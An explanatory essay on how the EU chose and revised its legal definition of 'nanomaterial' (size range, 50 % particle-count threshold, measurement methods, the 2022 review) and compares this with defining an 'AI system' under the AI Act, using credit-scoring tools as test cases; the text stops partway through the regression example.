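# Defining "nanomaterial" in EU law and the parallel with defining an AI system

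## Choosing the criterion and the threshold: the 2011 definition of nanomaterial

Nanomaterials are materials that consist of particles, or have internal structures, between 1 and 100 nanometres (nm) in size, a range called the nanoscale. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. Some nanomaterials have long been in use. Tyre makers began adding carbon black, a fine soot, to rubber in 1915, and by 2010 world production had passed 10 million tonnes a year. Others are used in sunscreen, where particles of titanium dioxide and zinc oxide block ultraviolet rays but let visible light through, so the lotion looks clear.

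The same chemical can behave differently at the nanoscale, mostly because small particles have so much surface for their mass. Lövestam, Rauscher and colleagues (2010) calculate the difference for silver in *Considerations on a Definition of Nanomaterial for Regulatory Purposes*, a report from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service. A solid ball of ten grams of silver has a surface of nearly 5 square centimetres. Divided into spheres 10 nm across, the same silver has a surface of almost 600 square metres, about 1.2 million times as much. Reactions often take place at surfaces, so the powder should be far more reactive. Particles this small may also cross barriers in the lung, the gut or the brain. Below about 30 nm, confining electrons in so little space starts to change a material's optical, electrical and magnetic properties. Bulk gold is inert,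 but gold particles smaller than 3 nm speed up certain chemical reactions.

The results of a safety test on the ordinary form of a chemical may therefore not hold for its nanoscale form, though this does not prove that nanomaterials are dangerous. The legal definition does not ban any material, but determines which materials are subject to extra duties under other laws, such as providing more data on hazard and exposure or using test methods adapted to small particles. EU cosmetics law, which had its own definition before 2011, requires manufacturers to print "nano" in brackets after the name of any nanomaterial ingredient.

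In 2009 the European Parliament asked for one science-based definition for all EU law. The European Commission responded with its *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2011). Like all Commission recommendations, it is not binding, and it only "invited" member states, EU agencies and companies to use its wording. The wording binds a company once legislators put it into a law, as they did for biocides in 2012, for medical devices in 2017 and, in 2018, for REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals. About a decade after the Recommendation, the EU faced a similar task for software when it had to define "AI system" for its AI Act.

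Under the 2011 text, a nanomaterial is a natural, incidental or manufactured material containing particles, at least half of which, by number, measure 1 to 100 nm in one or more external dimensions. Because one dimension is enough, the definition covers thin fibres and flat plates as well as grains. Particles count whether they are loose or bound in clusters, which are called agglomerates if weakly bound and aggregates if strongly bound or fused. The size test applies to the individual particles, called constituent particles, whether they are alone or inside a cluster. The drafters could have chosen differently on nearly every part of this definition.

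### Size as the only criterion

The obvious alternative was to define nanomaterials by their new properties, as others have done. Health Canada's working definition includes materials outside the nanoscale if they show nanoscale phenomena, and a 2017 reporting rule of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covers only materials made to have "unique and novel properties". The Nanotechnology Industries Association, a trade body, told the EU's advisers in 2010 that the criteria should "uniquely describe phenomena resulting from the spatial confinement of a material".

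These phenomena do not start at any one size. As Lövestam and colleagues explain, the electronic properties of cadmium selenide change dramatically below 5 nm, while the melting point of tin starts to drop steeply below 15 nm. Surface area per gram rises as particles shrink, without becoming "novel" at any particular size. A regulator would therefore have to study every material separately. Some advanced materials, such as the hollow shells that carry drugs through the body, also have no coarse version to compare their properties with. Each property on the list would need its own agreed method of measurement before anyone could enforce it, and size was the only feature that all the candidates shared.

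The Commission kept hazard out of the definition for a different reason. The European Commission's *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022), a staff document, calls a link to hazard "self-defeating", because the purpose of the special rules is to find out how risky each material is. That seems right, since if the definition covered only harmful materials, a material would have to be tested before anyone could tell whether the rules requiring the tests applied to it.

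But a rule based only on size covers many ordinary products. NanoDefine, an EU research project on measuring nanomaterials, noted that makers of conventional pigments, fillers and additives now had to check their products against the definition, whether or not anyone thought of those products as nanotechnology.

### The range from 1 to 100 nm

The lower limit caused little argument. It excludes most molecules and all single atoms, the largest of which (caesium) is about 0.6 nm across. It would also have excluded some forms of carbon that practically everyone regards as nanomaterials, so the drafters added these by name: fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules), graphene flakes and single-wall carbon nanotubes.

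The upper limit of 100 nm is harder to defend. The Commission had asked its Scientific Committee on Emerging and Newly Identified Health Risks (SCENIHR) for advice, and in December 2010 the committee reported that 100 nm was in common use but that no scientific evidence supported the value. It suggested that a single cut-off might be too limiting. The Commission repeated this finding in the preamble to its Recommendation but still adopted 100 nm.

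The Commission could have set the upper limit below or above 100 nm. Lövestam and colleagues considered 30 nm, since most effects peculiar to the nanoscale appear at that size or below, and conceded that 100 nm therefore "appears to be arbitrary". A 30 nm limit, however, would have excluded many clusters and drug carriers that are larger overall but owe their behaviour to nanoscale parts. They also considered higher limits, up to 1,000 nm, which would have included those structures but also more and more materials whose size does not affect their behaviour. One solid advantage of 100 nm was that standards bodies and foreign regulators already used it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives the range as "approximately" 1 to 100 nm. The Commission dropped "approximately" so that an inspector could decide definitively whether a material was within the range.

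In its 2022 review, the European Commission maintained that the vast majority of nanoscale phenomena occur within the 1–100 nm range. This supports 100 nm as a high enough upper limit for the definition's purpose, but it does not mean that a 99 nm particle differs in kind from a 101 nm one.

### Particles only, whatever their origin

ISO's definition also includes solid objects with nanoscale structure inside them or on their surface. The Commission left these out and covered only particles. Its scientific advisers had argued that the health concern is about particles that can move about, be inhaled or pass into cells. The carbon black in a finished tyre is fixed in the rubber, and the fine features of a computer chip are very unlikely to come loose in normal use.

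This reasoning is weaker for what happens after normal use. Lövestam and colleagues conceded that disposal might release particles, and under the Recommendation, future reviewers were to consider adding porous and composite materials. But most solids have some nanoscale structure on their surface, so a definition that counted such structure would cover nearly everything, and no laboratory method could show that a given material was free of it.

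On origin, by contrast, the Commission chose a broad definition. Most definitions elsewhere cover only engineered materials, but the EU text also includes natural particles and incidental ones, such as those in welding fumes. This is consistent if size is the criterion, because who made a particle, or why, cannot be inferred from its size. It can still look excessive, because homogenised milk and mayonnaise contain nanoscale structures from ordinary food processing. The drafters dealt with this by leaving the narrowing to individual laws. Food legislation, for example, applies only to "engineered" nanomaterials, and the biocides regulation covers natural and manufactured substances but omits the word "incidental".

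### Counting particles and the 50 % threshold

No real powder has particles of a single size, so the definition also needed a rule for mixtures. The first decision was whether to weigh the nanoscale particles or count them. Weight is misleading because it grows with the cube of the diameter. One particle 1 millimetre across weighs as much as a trillion particles of the same substance that are 100 nm across, so a few coarse grains can outweigh an enormous number of fine ones. SCENIHR therefore recommended a number-based size distribution, a count of the particles in each size range, and the Commission agreed. Counting is difficult in practice, and much of the definition's later history concerned that difficulty.

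The second decision was how large the share had to be. SCENIHR proposed 0.15 %, a figure that came from statistics and had nothing to do with toxicity. Suppose that the particle sizes in a powder follow a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s* (a measure of how widely the sizes spread). About 99.7 % of the particles then lie within three standard deviations of the mean. Half of the remaining 0.3 % lies below that band and half above it, so roughly 0.15 % of the particles are smaller than *m* − 3*s*. The powder reaches the threshold when

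*m* − 3*s* ≤ 100 nm.

Take a powder with a mean of 250 nm and a standard deviation of 60 nm. The sum is 250 − 180 = 70 nm, so the powder counts as a nanomaterial, even though more than 99 % of its particles are too big to be nanoscale. With a standard deviation of 40 nm the result is 130 nm and the powder is out. (Many real powders have lopsided distributions, for which the rule is only a rough guide.)

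The Nanotechnology Industries Association objected to the 0.15 % threshold in the 2010 consultation, and the European Commission also rejected it. So many materials would have qualified that the category would have been of little use for regulation. The Commission set the threshold at 50 %, more than 300 times higher, and explained that it would be "misleading" to call something a nanomaterial if it contained only a small number of nanoscale particles. It added a flexibility clause that allowed a threshold as low as 1 % in particular laws where there was special concern.

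The 50 % threshold is thus a naming rule, under which a material is named after what most of its particles are. The Commission did not present it as anything more. It wrote in the preamble that there was "no unequivocal scientific basis" for any particular value, and in 2022 it still described 50 % as a convention. Other bodies set quite different thresholds, some before 2011 and some after.

| Who drew the line | Share that must be nanoscale | Measured by |
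|---|---|---|
| SCENIHR | 0.15 % | number |
| Swiss guideline on safety data sheets | 1 % | number |
| Australian working definition | 10 % | number |
| European Commission, 2011 | 50 % | number |
| European trade unions (ETUC) | 80 % for a nanomaterial; 10 to 80 % for a mixture of nanoscale and ordinary forms | number |
| US EPA | 1 % | mass |
| Chemical industry associations (US, German and international) | 10 % | mass |

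Number and mass don't convert at a fixed rate, so the table can't be read as a scale from strict to lenient. In a powder of spheres of two sizes, 50 nm and 500 nm, each large sphere weighs as much as a thousand small ones. If half the spheres are small, the powder meets the Commission's threshold, yet the small ones make up only 0.1 % of its mass. To reach the EPA's 1 % by mass, about 91 % of the spheres would have to be small, and to reach the industry associations' 10 %, about 99 %. The EPA's threshold is therefore much harder to reach than the Commission's for this powder. For a powder of 90 nm and 110 nm spheres, the EPA's threshold is easier to reach, since 1 % by mass then corresponds to about 2 % by number.

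Only the trade unions' proposal addresses the abrupt cutoff at the threshold. A material with 40 % nanoscale particles is not a nanomaterial under the Commission's rule, but the unions would have classed it as a mixture with a nanoscale component. The Commission wanted a yes-or-no classification. It could fairly point out that falling below the threshold does not exempt a material from safety law. The European Food Safety Authority, for example, has guidance for assessing conventional food materials that contain some nanoparticles.

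### Maynard and Stamm in *Nature*

In the summer before the Recommendation came out, two scientists argued in the journal *Nature* over whether regulators should define nanomaterials at all. Andrew Maynard, who directed the Risk Science Center at the University of Michigan, had strongly supported a definition five years earlier but changed his mind as the evidence came in. He explained why that April in an essay, Nanowerk's *Why we don't need a regulatory definition for nanomaterials* (2011). Particles can enter the body even when they are tens of micrometres across, hundreds of times the nanoscale limit. At that size and below, they can do harm in different ways at different sizes, and Maynard saw no rules that hold specifically at the nanoscale. He thought SCENIHR had started from the premise that a definition was urgently needed and then contorted itself to supply one. He was also alarmed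 that a Commission official had called the choice of definition a policy decision.

In his *Nature* article of July 2011, he wrote that a "one size fits all" definition "will fail to capture what is important for addressing risk" (quoted in *Don’t Define Nanomaterials*, a summary by NANOTEC, a nanotechnology centre in Thailand). Shape, porosity, surface area and chemistry matter as well as size. He proposed that regulators instead work from a list of nine or ten attributes, each with a value that triggers action, and adjust the values as knowledge grows.

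Hermann Stamm of the JRC, a co-author of its 2010 report, replied in August in a letter that NANOTEC's *Risk Factors* summarises. He acknowledged that nanomaterials are varied, but wrote that a definition should pick out a broad group of materials for regulators to look at, harmful or not, and that size was the best basis for such a group. He added that labelling required a definition, which would also help industry and regulators see where a specific safety assessment might be necessary.

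Maynard had the stronger scientific argument, and the JRC acknowledged in its own report that it had found no direct relationship between size and novel effects that holds across materials. But his alternative would have been hard to apply. To use a trigger value for porosity or surface chemistry, a regulator must already know the porosity or surface chemistry of the product, and in 2011 companies often had no duty to find out. Maynard thought that an expert panel knew enough to make a start for many materials. Even so, each attribute would have needed a standard method of measurement, when laboratories could not yet agree on how to measure size. The list would also have needed nine or ten arbitrary thresholds. Size was still one of the attributes, as Bergeson (2011) records in *JRC-IHCP Argues for Definition of Engineered Nanomaterials*.

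Stamm's reply works if the definition is only a first screening that selects materials for a closer look and leaves the judgement of risk to a later step. It is less convincing for labelling, where the word "nano" either goes on the packet or doesn't. Screening can also err in both directions, sending harmless pigments for assessment and letting through a hazardous powder whose particles are mostly 150 nm across. Stamm's argument shows that there should be thresholds, but not that 100 nm and 50 % are the right ones. After the Recommendation appeared, the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, took a position close to his. Its *EC definition of nanomaterial provides proper basis* accepted the text as a foundation for regulation while listing scientific issues that lawmakers would still have to deal with.

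Maynard and Stamm did agree on the need to allow for new evidence. Maynard wanted adjustable trigger values, and Stamm acknowledged that the definition would need revising. The Commission gave itself until December 2014 to review the text, and in particular to consider whether the 50 % threshold should be raised or lowered.

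## Testing a material and revising the definition in 2022

To apply the definition to a powder, a laboratory needs the median size of the constituent particles. If the median is 100 nm or less, at least half of the particles are that size or smaller, so the powder meets the 50 % threshold. The median is hard to measure, and the difficulties laboratories had with it explain several of the changes the Commission made in 2022.

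### From powder to median

*Guidance on the implementation of the Commission Recommendation 2022/C 229/01* (Rauscher, Kestens et al., 2023) describes the JRC's procedure for the revised definition. Most of the procedure also applies to the 2011 text. The analyst first checks whether the definition can apply, and excludes liquids, sprays, single molecules, solid blocks with a fine internal structure and most finished products before measuring anything. For a tyre, for example, the laboratory tests the carbon black and silica, not the tyre.

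The analyst then usually does a quick screening of a dry powder for surface area. She exposes the powder to nitrogen, calculates the surface from the amount of gas that sticks to it, and divides by the volume of the solid. This gives the specific surface area by volume, in square metres per cubic centimetre (m²/cm³), which rises as particles get smaller. Under the 2022 text, a powder with a value below 6 m²/cm³ is not a nanomaterial. A higher value is inconclusive, because pores and irregular shapes also add surface.

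If the question is still open, the analyst has to separate the particles by wetting the powder, breaking up its clusters with ultrasound and keeping them from forming again. Clusters that remain after too little ultrasound can be mistaken for large particles. Too much can destroy the particles or make them clump again, and the tip of the probe may shed particles into the sample.

The analyst then dries a drop of the suspension on a small grid, photographs it under an electron microscope, and identifies the constituent particles. The result depends heavily on how the analyst treats clusters. Rauscher and colleagues show one image of zinc oxide with four different counts. Counting only the loose particles gives 2. Counting each cluster as one particle as well gives 7. The total rises to 41 if the analyst counts the particles inside agglomerates separately, and to 104 if the analyst does the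 same for aggregates. The definition requires this last count. But if the particles in an aggregate have fused so thoroughly that no boundary is visible, the whole aggregate counts as one particle at its own, larger size.

For each particle, the analyst measures the smallest outer dimension, such as the width of a fibre or the thickness of a plate. This is usually measured as callipers would, by finding the narrowest gap between two parallel lines that touch the outline on opposite sides. This method can overstate the size of a particle shaped like a boomerang or a star, so for irregular particles the JRC recommends also measuring the largest circle that fits inside the outline. Software then finds the median size.

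In *NanoDefiner Framework and e-Tool Revisited According to the European Commission’s Nanomaterial Definition*, Brüngel and colleagues (2023) applied the revised procedure to five materials, using measurements from the NanoDefine project.

| Material | Surface area by volume (m²/cm³) | Median size | Nanomaterial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methacrylate copolymer (a plastic) | 1 | not needed | no |
| Calcium carbonate, fine grade | 15 | 153 nm | no |
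| Pigment yellow 83 | 93 | 39 nm | yes |
| Barium sulphate, ultrafine grade | 149 | 76 nm | yes |
| Multi-walled carbon nanotubes | 480 | 12 nm | yes |

All five get the same classification under the 2011 text. That is reassuring, but these were fairly easy cases because no median is within 20 nm of the limit.

### Light scattering and borderline materials

Electron microscopes are expensive and not every laboratory has one, so companies often prefer bulk methods, which measure thousands of particles at once. In one common method, dynamic light scattering, an instrument shines a laser through a suspension and calculates particle size from how quickly the scattered light flickers, since small particles jitter faster than large ones.

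The method tends to overestimate size because large particles dominate the signal. When particles are much smaller than the wavelength of the light, scattering grows with the sixth power of the diameter, so one particle of 100 nm scatters about as much light as a million particles of 10 nm. The instrument also registers a cluster as a single particle, and it reports the diameter of an equivalent sphere, which for a long nanotube is much greater than the width that matters for the definition. Software can convert the result into a count of particles by size, but the conversion is reliable only if the particles have the same regular shape and nearly the same size. The European Commission said in its 2022 review that classifying such uniform materials is "most likely trivial" anyway.

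Because these errors mostly run in one direction, the JRC accepts particle sizes from bulk methods as proof that a material is a nanomaterial, but not as proof that it isn't. A median of 100 nm or less is enough, as with the barium sulphate in the table, which Brüngel and colleagues classified by light scattering and then confirmed under the microscope. If the median is above 100 nm, the sample has to be examined under a microscope.

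Even sound methods give sizes that differ by several nanometres, because they measure slightly different quantities and average them differently. Rauscher and colleagues cite a reference material made of silica particles, whose certified size ranges from about 81 nm by X-ray scattering to 93 nm by light scattering, with electron microscopy at about 84 nm. All the values are below the 100 nm limit, so the classification is the same. For silica particles 15 % larger, the same relative spread would run from 93 to 107 nm, on both sides of the limit.

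Requiring a microscope for negative results removes some of these conflicts, but two microscopists can still disagree if they take different samples or measure different dimensions of an irregular particle. The European Commission acknowledged that such differences can lead to opposite conclusions and called on companies to be open about how they measured. An inspector could then see why two results differ, but would still have no rule for deciding which one to accept.

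### A worked example with spheres

The exclusion of materials below 6 m²/cm³ was new in 2022, and a simple calculation shows what it can do. A sphere of diameter *d* has a surface of π*d*² and a volume of π*d*³/6. For a powder of solid spheres, with the diameters in nanometres, the specific surface area by volume in m²/cm³ is therefore

*S* = 6,000 × (sum of all *d*²) ÷ (sum of all *d*³).

If every sphere is 100 nm wide, *S* is 60. If every sphere is 1,000 nm wide, it is 6.

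Material A consists of 600 spheres with a diameter of 50 nm and 400 with a diameter of 300 nm. The nanoscale spheres make up 60 % of the total number but about 0.7 % of the mass. The squared diameters add up to 37.5 million nm² and the cubed diameters to 10.875 billion nm³, so *S* is about 21 m²/cm³. Material A is a nanomaterial under both the 2011 and the 2022 text.

Material B has the same 600 small spheres, but its 400 large ones are 5,000 nm wide. The nanoscale share is still 60 % by number, but the large spheres now account for almost all the surface and volume, so *S* falls to about 1.2 m²/cm³. Material B was a nanomaterial under the 2011 definition but is not one under the 2022 text.

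The 2011 text expressly resolved this conflict in favour of particle count, so a material that qualified by count remained a nanomaterial even if its surface area was low. The 2022 text reverses that priority, and a few coarse particles can be enough to exclude a material. If 999 spheres out of 1,000 are 50 nm wide and the last is 5,000 nm wide, *S* is about 1.3 m²/cm³, and the powder is excluded even though 99.9 % of its particles are nanoscale.

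The Commission added the exclusion because it is hard to prove by counting that a material is not a nanomaterial, since an analyst may always have missed the smallest particles. The Commission relied on NanoDefine, which had measured a large set of commercial materials and concluded with great certainty that those at or below 6 m²/cm³ would not qualify as nanomaterials by particle count. Material B may therefore be rare in trade. Laboratories are also most likely to misjudge this kind of material, because most methods cannot cover both 50 nm and 5,000 nm in one measurement.

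Another argument Rauscher and colleagues give for the exclusion seems to count against it. They point out that adding an equal number of nanoscale particles to a powder of 1,000 nm particles barely changes its surface area. But the mixture has then reached the 50 % threshold, which the surface measurement does not reveal. In its review, the European Commission rejected an exclusion based on mass, partly because a limited number of large particles could then take many materials out of the definition. The surface-area rule has the same effect on material B.

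The Commission nevertheless maintained that its clarifications would only slightly increase and decrease the number of nanomaterials, and that the scope "has not really changed". NanoDefine's results make this plausible for products on the market, but the revised text does change the scope for material B.

### The review, 2013 to 2022

The review ended in June 2022, seven and a half years after its deadline, although preparations had started well before it. In August and September 2013 the JRC invited 255 organisations and companies to describe their experience with the definition, and 63 replied, about two-thirds of them companies and trade associations. Most wanted changes. They found words such as "contain" and "unbound" unclear and the particle count hard to carry out, and many preferred the definitions of ISO and other standards bodies.

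The JRC published three reports in 2014 and 2015, the last of which set out options for a revision. The final consultation did not follow until May and June 2021. It drew 137 responses, of which 74 came from industry, 20 from citizens, 17 from public authorities, 10 from public research organisations, 8 from NGOs and 8 from private service providers. Several respondents asked why the Commission had made no progress since 2012.

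Many of the changes in the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) concern wording. A nanomaterial must now "consist of" particles rather than "contain" them. Under the old wording, a company could think that a paint with a nanoscale ingredient was itself a nanomaterial. Inconsistent translations added to the confusion, since the French and German versions used a word for "contain" and the Dutch and Danish versions used a word for "consist of".

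The particles must also be solid, because droplets and bubbles change shape too easily to have a fixed size. Constituent particles in clusters must be "identifiable", because microscopy has limits. Some companies and trade associations wanted to stop counting the particles inside aggregates, but the Commission refused because particles can keep their special properties when they stick together. Aggregated titanium dioxide, for example, still absorbs ultraviolet light. To make counting more practical, the Commission allowed laboratories to ignore particles larger than 100 micrometres in at least two dimensions.

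The 2022 revision removed the list of carbon materials that the 2011 text had included by name. It instead covers any fibre or plate thinner than 1 nm whose other dimensions exceed 100 nm, whatever its chemistry. This adds nanotubes made of other elements and some clays, so the Commission expected the number of nanomaterials to rise. Of the 57 respondents who answered questions about this change, 11 said they might be producing or importing newly covered materials.

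Fullerenes, by contrast, fall outside the 2022 definition, because each one is a single molecule and the text states that single molecules are not particles. The earlier position was also odd. Read strictly, it made fullerenes smaller than 1 nm nanomaterials because the list named them, but not larger ones, because the Commission's explanatory notes already excluded single molecules.

The 2011 text had also allowed a law to classify a material as a nanomaterial if its surface area exceeded 60 m²/cm³. The Commission deleted this option because pores inside large particles can produce a false positive. It first proposed a threshold of 5 m²/cm³ for the new exclusion of materials with a low surface area, then raised this to 6 after respondents asked why it had not used the value NanoDefine verified.

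### Deleting the flexibility clause

The deletion of the flexibility clause met more resistance than any other change. The clause had let legislators lower the 50 % threshold in particular laws. No EU law ever used it, though France included it in the decree that set up its national register of nanomaterials.

The Commission gave practical reasons for removing it. With several thresholds in force, a material could be a nanomaterial under one law but not another. Laboratories would need guidance for a wide range of values, and legislators would need a procedure for choosing each one. The Commission added that lowering the threshold would not solve the underlying problem, because some materials of concern would always fall just below it.

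In the 2021 consultation, 71 % of respondents agreed with the deletion and 13 % disagreed. This was partly because more than half of the respondents came from industry, which strongly supported the deletion, while only eight were NGOs, which strongly opposed it. Public authorities showed no clear preference. Opponents argued that the 50 % threshold was already too high for managing risk. Some added that companies had been required to supply extra data on nanomaterials under REACH only since January 2020, too recently to conclude that nobody needed the clause.

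The European Commission replied that sector laws can still regulate materials below the 50 % threshold. It gave the example of the European Food Safety Authority's guidance, which uses a threshold of 10 % and also considers particles up to 250 or even 500 nm.

The food guidance partly supports this reply. But other mechanisms the Commission cited, such as evaluating individual substances under REACH, normally start only after some sign of concern. The special rules for nanomaterials exist to collect data before that point, which was the Commission's own reason for keeping hazard out of the definition. A powder with 40 % nanoscale particles may therefore miss the early scrutiny that a powder with 50 % receives. The deletion changed little in the short run because no EU law had lowered the threshold, but opponents of the deletion lost a ready-made basis for lowering it in a future law.

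### Which laws adopted the definition

REACH and the laws on biocides and medical devices adopted the core of the 2011 text, including the list of carbon materials, but not the option to classify a material by its surface area.

All three laws copied the wording into their own text, so the 2022 revision did not change them automatically. Brüngel and colleagues noted in March 2023 that the laws still followed the 2011 version, and the JRC told companies in its guidance to keep applying each law as it stood until legislators updated it. The smallest fullerenes still counted as nanomaterials under REACH, although the Commission's current definition no longer covered them. To prevent such gaps, the Commission recommended that laws refer to its latest definition instead of copying it.

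Food and cosmetics law kept their own definitions. Food law covers only engineered nanomaterials and also links them to their function. Cosmetics law covers intentionally manufactured materials that are insoluble or persist in the body, including those with nanoscale internal structures. A soluble powder of 50 nm particles can therefore be a nanoform under REACH but fall outside the cosmetics definition. Neither food nor cosmetics law sets a minimum share of nanoscale particles. In the 2021 consultation, 78 % of respondents favoured a common definition across sectors. The food and cosmetics sectors had begun to look at aligning their definitions soon after 2011, but once the review started in 2014 they decided to wait for its result, so the long review delayed this alignment.

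The separate definitions are hard to apply. Food law refers to properties characteristic of the nanoscale, and cosmetics law to "insoluble" materials, without defining either term well enough for a laboratory to test. Without a minimum share of nanoscale particles, it is also unclear whether a trace is enough for a material to qualify. Measurement problems also remained unsolved, and in 2019 it was still nearly impossible in practice to classify nanomaterials as the rules on cosmetics, food and biocides required. Materials that nobody can classify may miss the extra safety checks, and companies cannot tell in advance which duties will apply to them.

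The European Commission was more optimistic in 2022, concluding that accessible methods existed for many nanomaterials. Part of the disagreement is probably due to differences in the samples. A manufacturer can test its raw powder once, for a registration file, whereas an inspector may have only the finished cream or food.

By March 2023, work had begun on bringing the new definition into cosmetics law and harmonising the definitions in the other sectors. The Commission recommended leaving the 2022 text unchanged for at least five years to give legislators time to adopt it.

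## Writing and applying the definition of an AI system

In April 2021, shortly before its last consultation on nanomaterials, the European Commission proposed a law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and lending, and requires openness about some others, such as chatbots. These rules apply only to an "AI system", so the definition in Article 3(1) determines which software they can cover. (A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those underlying chatbots.) Unlike the nanomaterial definition, which bound nobody until other laws adopted it, the definition of an AI system was part of a binding law from the start. It has applied since 2 February 2025.

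### From a list of techniques to the OECD's wording

The Commission's proposal defined an AI system as software that developers had built using at least one technique listed in an annex and that could produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for goals set by people. The annex listed machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which software reasons from facts and rules written by experts. It also listed statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

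Critics objected that this covered most software, and the last group supports their objection. A spreadsheet that fits a trend line uses a statistical method, and a route planner uses search. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed the statistical group in December 2022. In June 2023 the European Parliament dropped the list of techniques and borrowed most of its wording from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that had published a definition in 2019. The OECD was then revising that definition and finished in November 2023, a month before the negotiators agreed on the Act. The negotiators adopted most of the new text.

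| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | as OECD 2023 |
| What the system does | makes outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | as OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus content | as OECD 2023 |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | different systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | as OECD 2019 |
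| Adaptiveness | not mentioned | systems also vary in this | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

The new wording on goals covers systems that learn from data and may pursue an aim that nobody wrote down. The word "content" extends the definition to software that generates text and images.

In its 2019 sentence on autonomy, the OECD meant that some AI systems are more autonomous than others. The sentence could be misread as requiring each system to run at several levels of autonomy, so the OECD reworded it. The EU's legislators kept the old phrase and moved it from a separate sentence into the definition itself, where it looks even more like a condition that every system must meet.

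The EU's definition of an AI system borrows from the OECD's. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most legal definitions descend from the OECD's. This shared origin has made laws in different countries more alike, but it has also spread the same ambiguities.

### The seven elements

The AI Act required the European Commission to explain the Act's definition of an AI system. The Commission released its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* in February 2025 and formally adopted them in July. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding interpretation of the Act. The guidelines divide the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements.

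| Element | The Commission's reading | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | runs on hardware and software, including quantum and biological computers | no software |
| Autonomy | some reasonable independence from human involvement | fully manual systems |
| Adaptiveness | learning while in use; optional | nothing |
| Objectives | goals written into the system or deducible from its behaviour | practically nothing |
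| Inference | working out how to generate outputs, using AI techniques | simpler traditional software |
| Outputs | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | practically nothing |
| Influence | effects on physical objects or digital spaces | practically nothing |

An AI system must run on a machine, have objectives and produce outputs that can influence something. Villalobos-Quesada's *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* (2026) shows how little these elements exclude, since a tax calculator, a rule-based spell checker and an appointment scheduler all meet them. Autonomy is also required, but the threshold is low. The Commission accepts software that needs a person to type in the data, as long as it then produces the output by itself, so a pocket calculator would meet this requirement.

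Engineers often use "inference" to mean running a finished model on new data, but the Commission reads it more broadly. It takes "infers how to generate outputs" to refer mainly to the building phase, when a system derives a model from data or applies reasoning to knowledge that experts have encoded. The Commission adds that an element of the definition need not be present throughout a system's life, so a program that learned from data before its release and has not changed since can still be an AI system.

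The preamble to the Act excludes "simpler traditional software" and systems that run on rules defined solely by people. The Commission turned this into four groups:

- Software that speeds up or approximates established methods of mathematical optimisation, such as a machine-learning component that estimates cloud physics in a weather forecast, or one that allocates a satellite's bandwidth.
- Basic data processing, including database filters, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards and the statistical analysis of surveys.
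- Classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer. The example is a chess program that searches ahead and rates each position by a formula.
- Simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's.

These exclusions fit badly with the rest of the guidelines. The Commission excludes the chess program but lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make software AI. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, worked much like the excluded program, and the OECD treats it as an AI system whose good moves come from its ability to reason about future positions. The preamble calls for close alignment with international organisations on this definition. One paragraph of the guidelines calls early expert systems for medical diagnosis a "prominent example" of AI, while another mentions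 "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. The Commission excludes the weather component because of the job it does, even though the component might be a neural network trained on huge amounts of data and the inference test is about how a system works out its outputs.

### Three credit-scoring tools

Lending is a good test because the stakes are high. The Act lists evaluating people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that this entry has been a significant focus for the financial sector. Whether a scoring tool is an AI system determines whether its provider must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight under the Act.

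Suppose a lender decides on loan applications using three facts: the number of payments missed in the past year (*m*), debts as a share of annual income (*d*) and years in the current job (*y*). It could automate the decision in three ways.

A loan officer could write a table of rules from experience. Each missed payment adds 8 points, each 10% of annual income owed adds 2, and each year in the job takes off 1. The lender refuses anyone with 17 points or more.

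The lender could instead use logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. A program goes through thousands of past loans and finds the weights that best fit the record of who repaid. Suppose it arrives at

*z* = −3 + 0.8*m* + 2*d* − 0.1*y*, with a probability of default of 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

For an applicant with two missed payments, debts of half a year's income and five years in the job, *z* is −3 + 1.6 + 1 − 0.5 = −0.9, and the probability of default is about 29 %. A lender that refuses everyone above 20 % would refuse this applicant. Without the missed payments, the probability would be about 8 %, and the lender would accept.

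The third option is a neural network trained on the same loans. It passes the three facts through layers of small calculations with perhaps thousands of weights. It may learn that a missed payment matters less for someone with a long career, but nobody can easily tell from the weights why it produced a particular result.

The three tools differ only on inference. All of them run on machines, turn typed data into a score without further help, have an objective and affect whether someone gets a loan. None of them changes after release, but the definition does not require that.

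The neural network is an AI system on any ordinary reading, since it learned from data and the Commission names deep learning as an AI technique. The officer's table is outside the definition because a person wrote every rule. This would be less certain if the lender had hundreds of rules and a program that chained them together to reach a conclusion. The Commission would then probably call that an expert system, which counts as AI, but the Commission does not say how complex a set of rules has to be.

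The regression is hard to classify because it derived its weights from data, which is how the preamble describes machine learning. But in one sentence of its guidelines, the Commission excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimisation or to speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". It adds that such models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and that many years of established use may be a sign of this.

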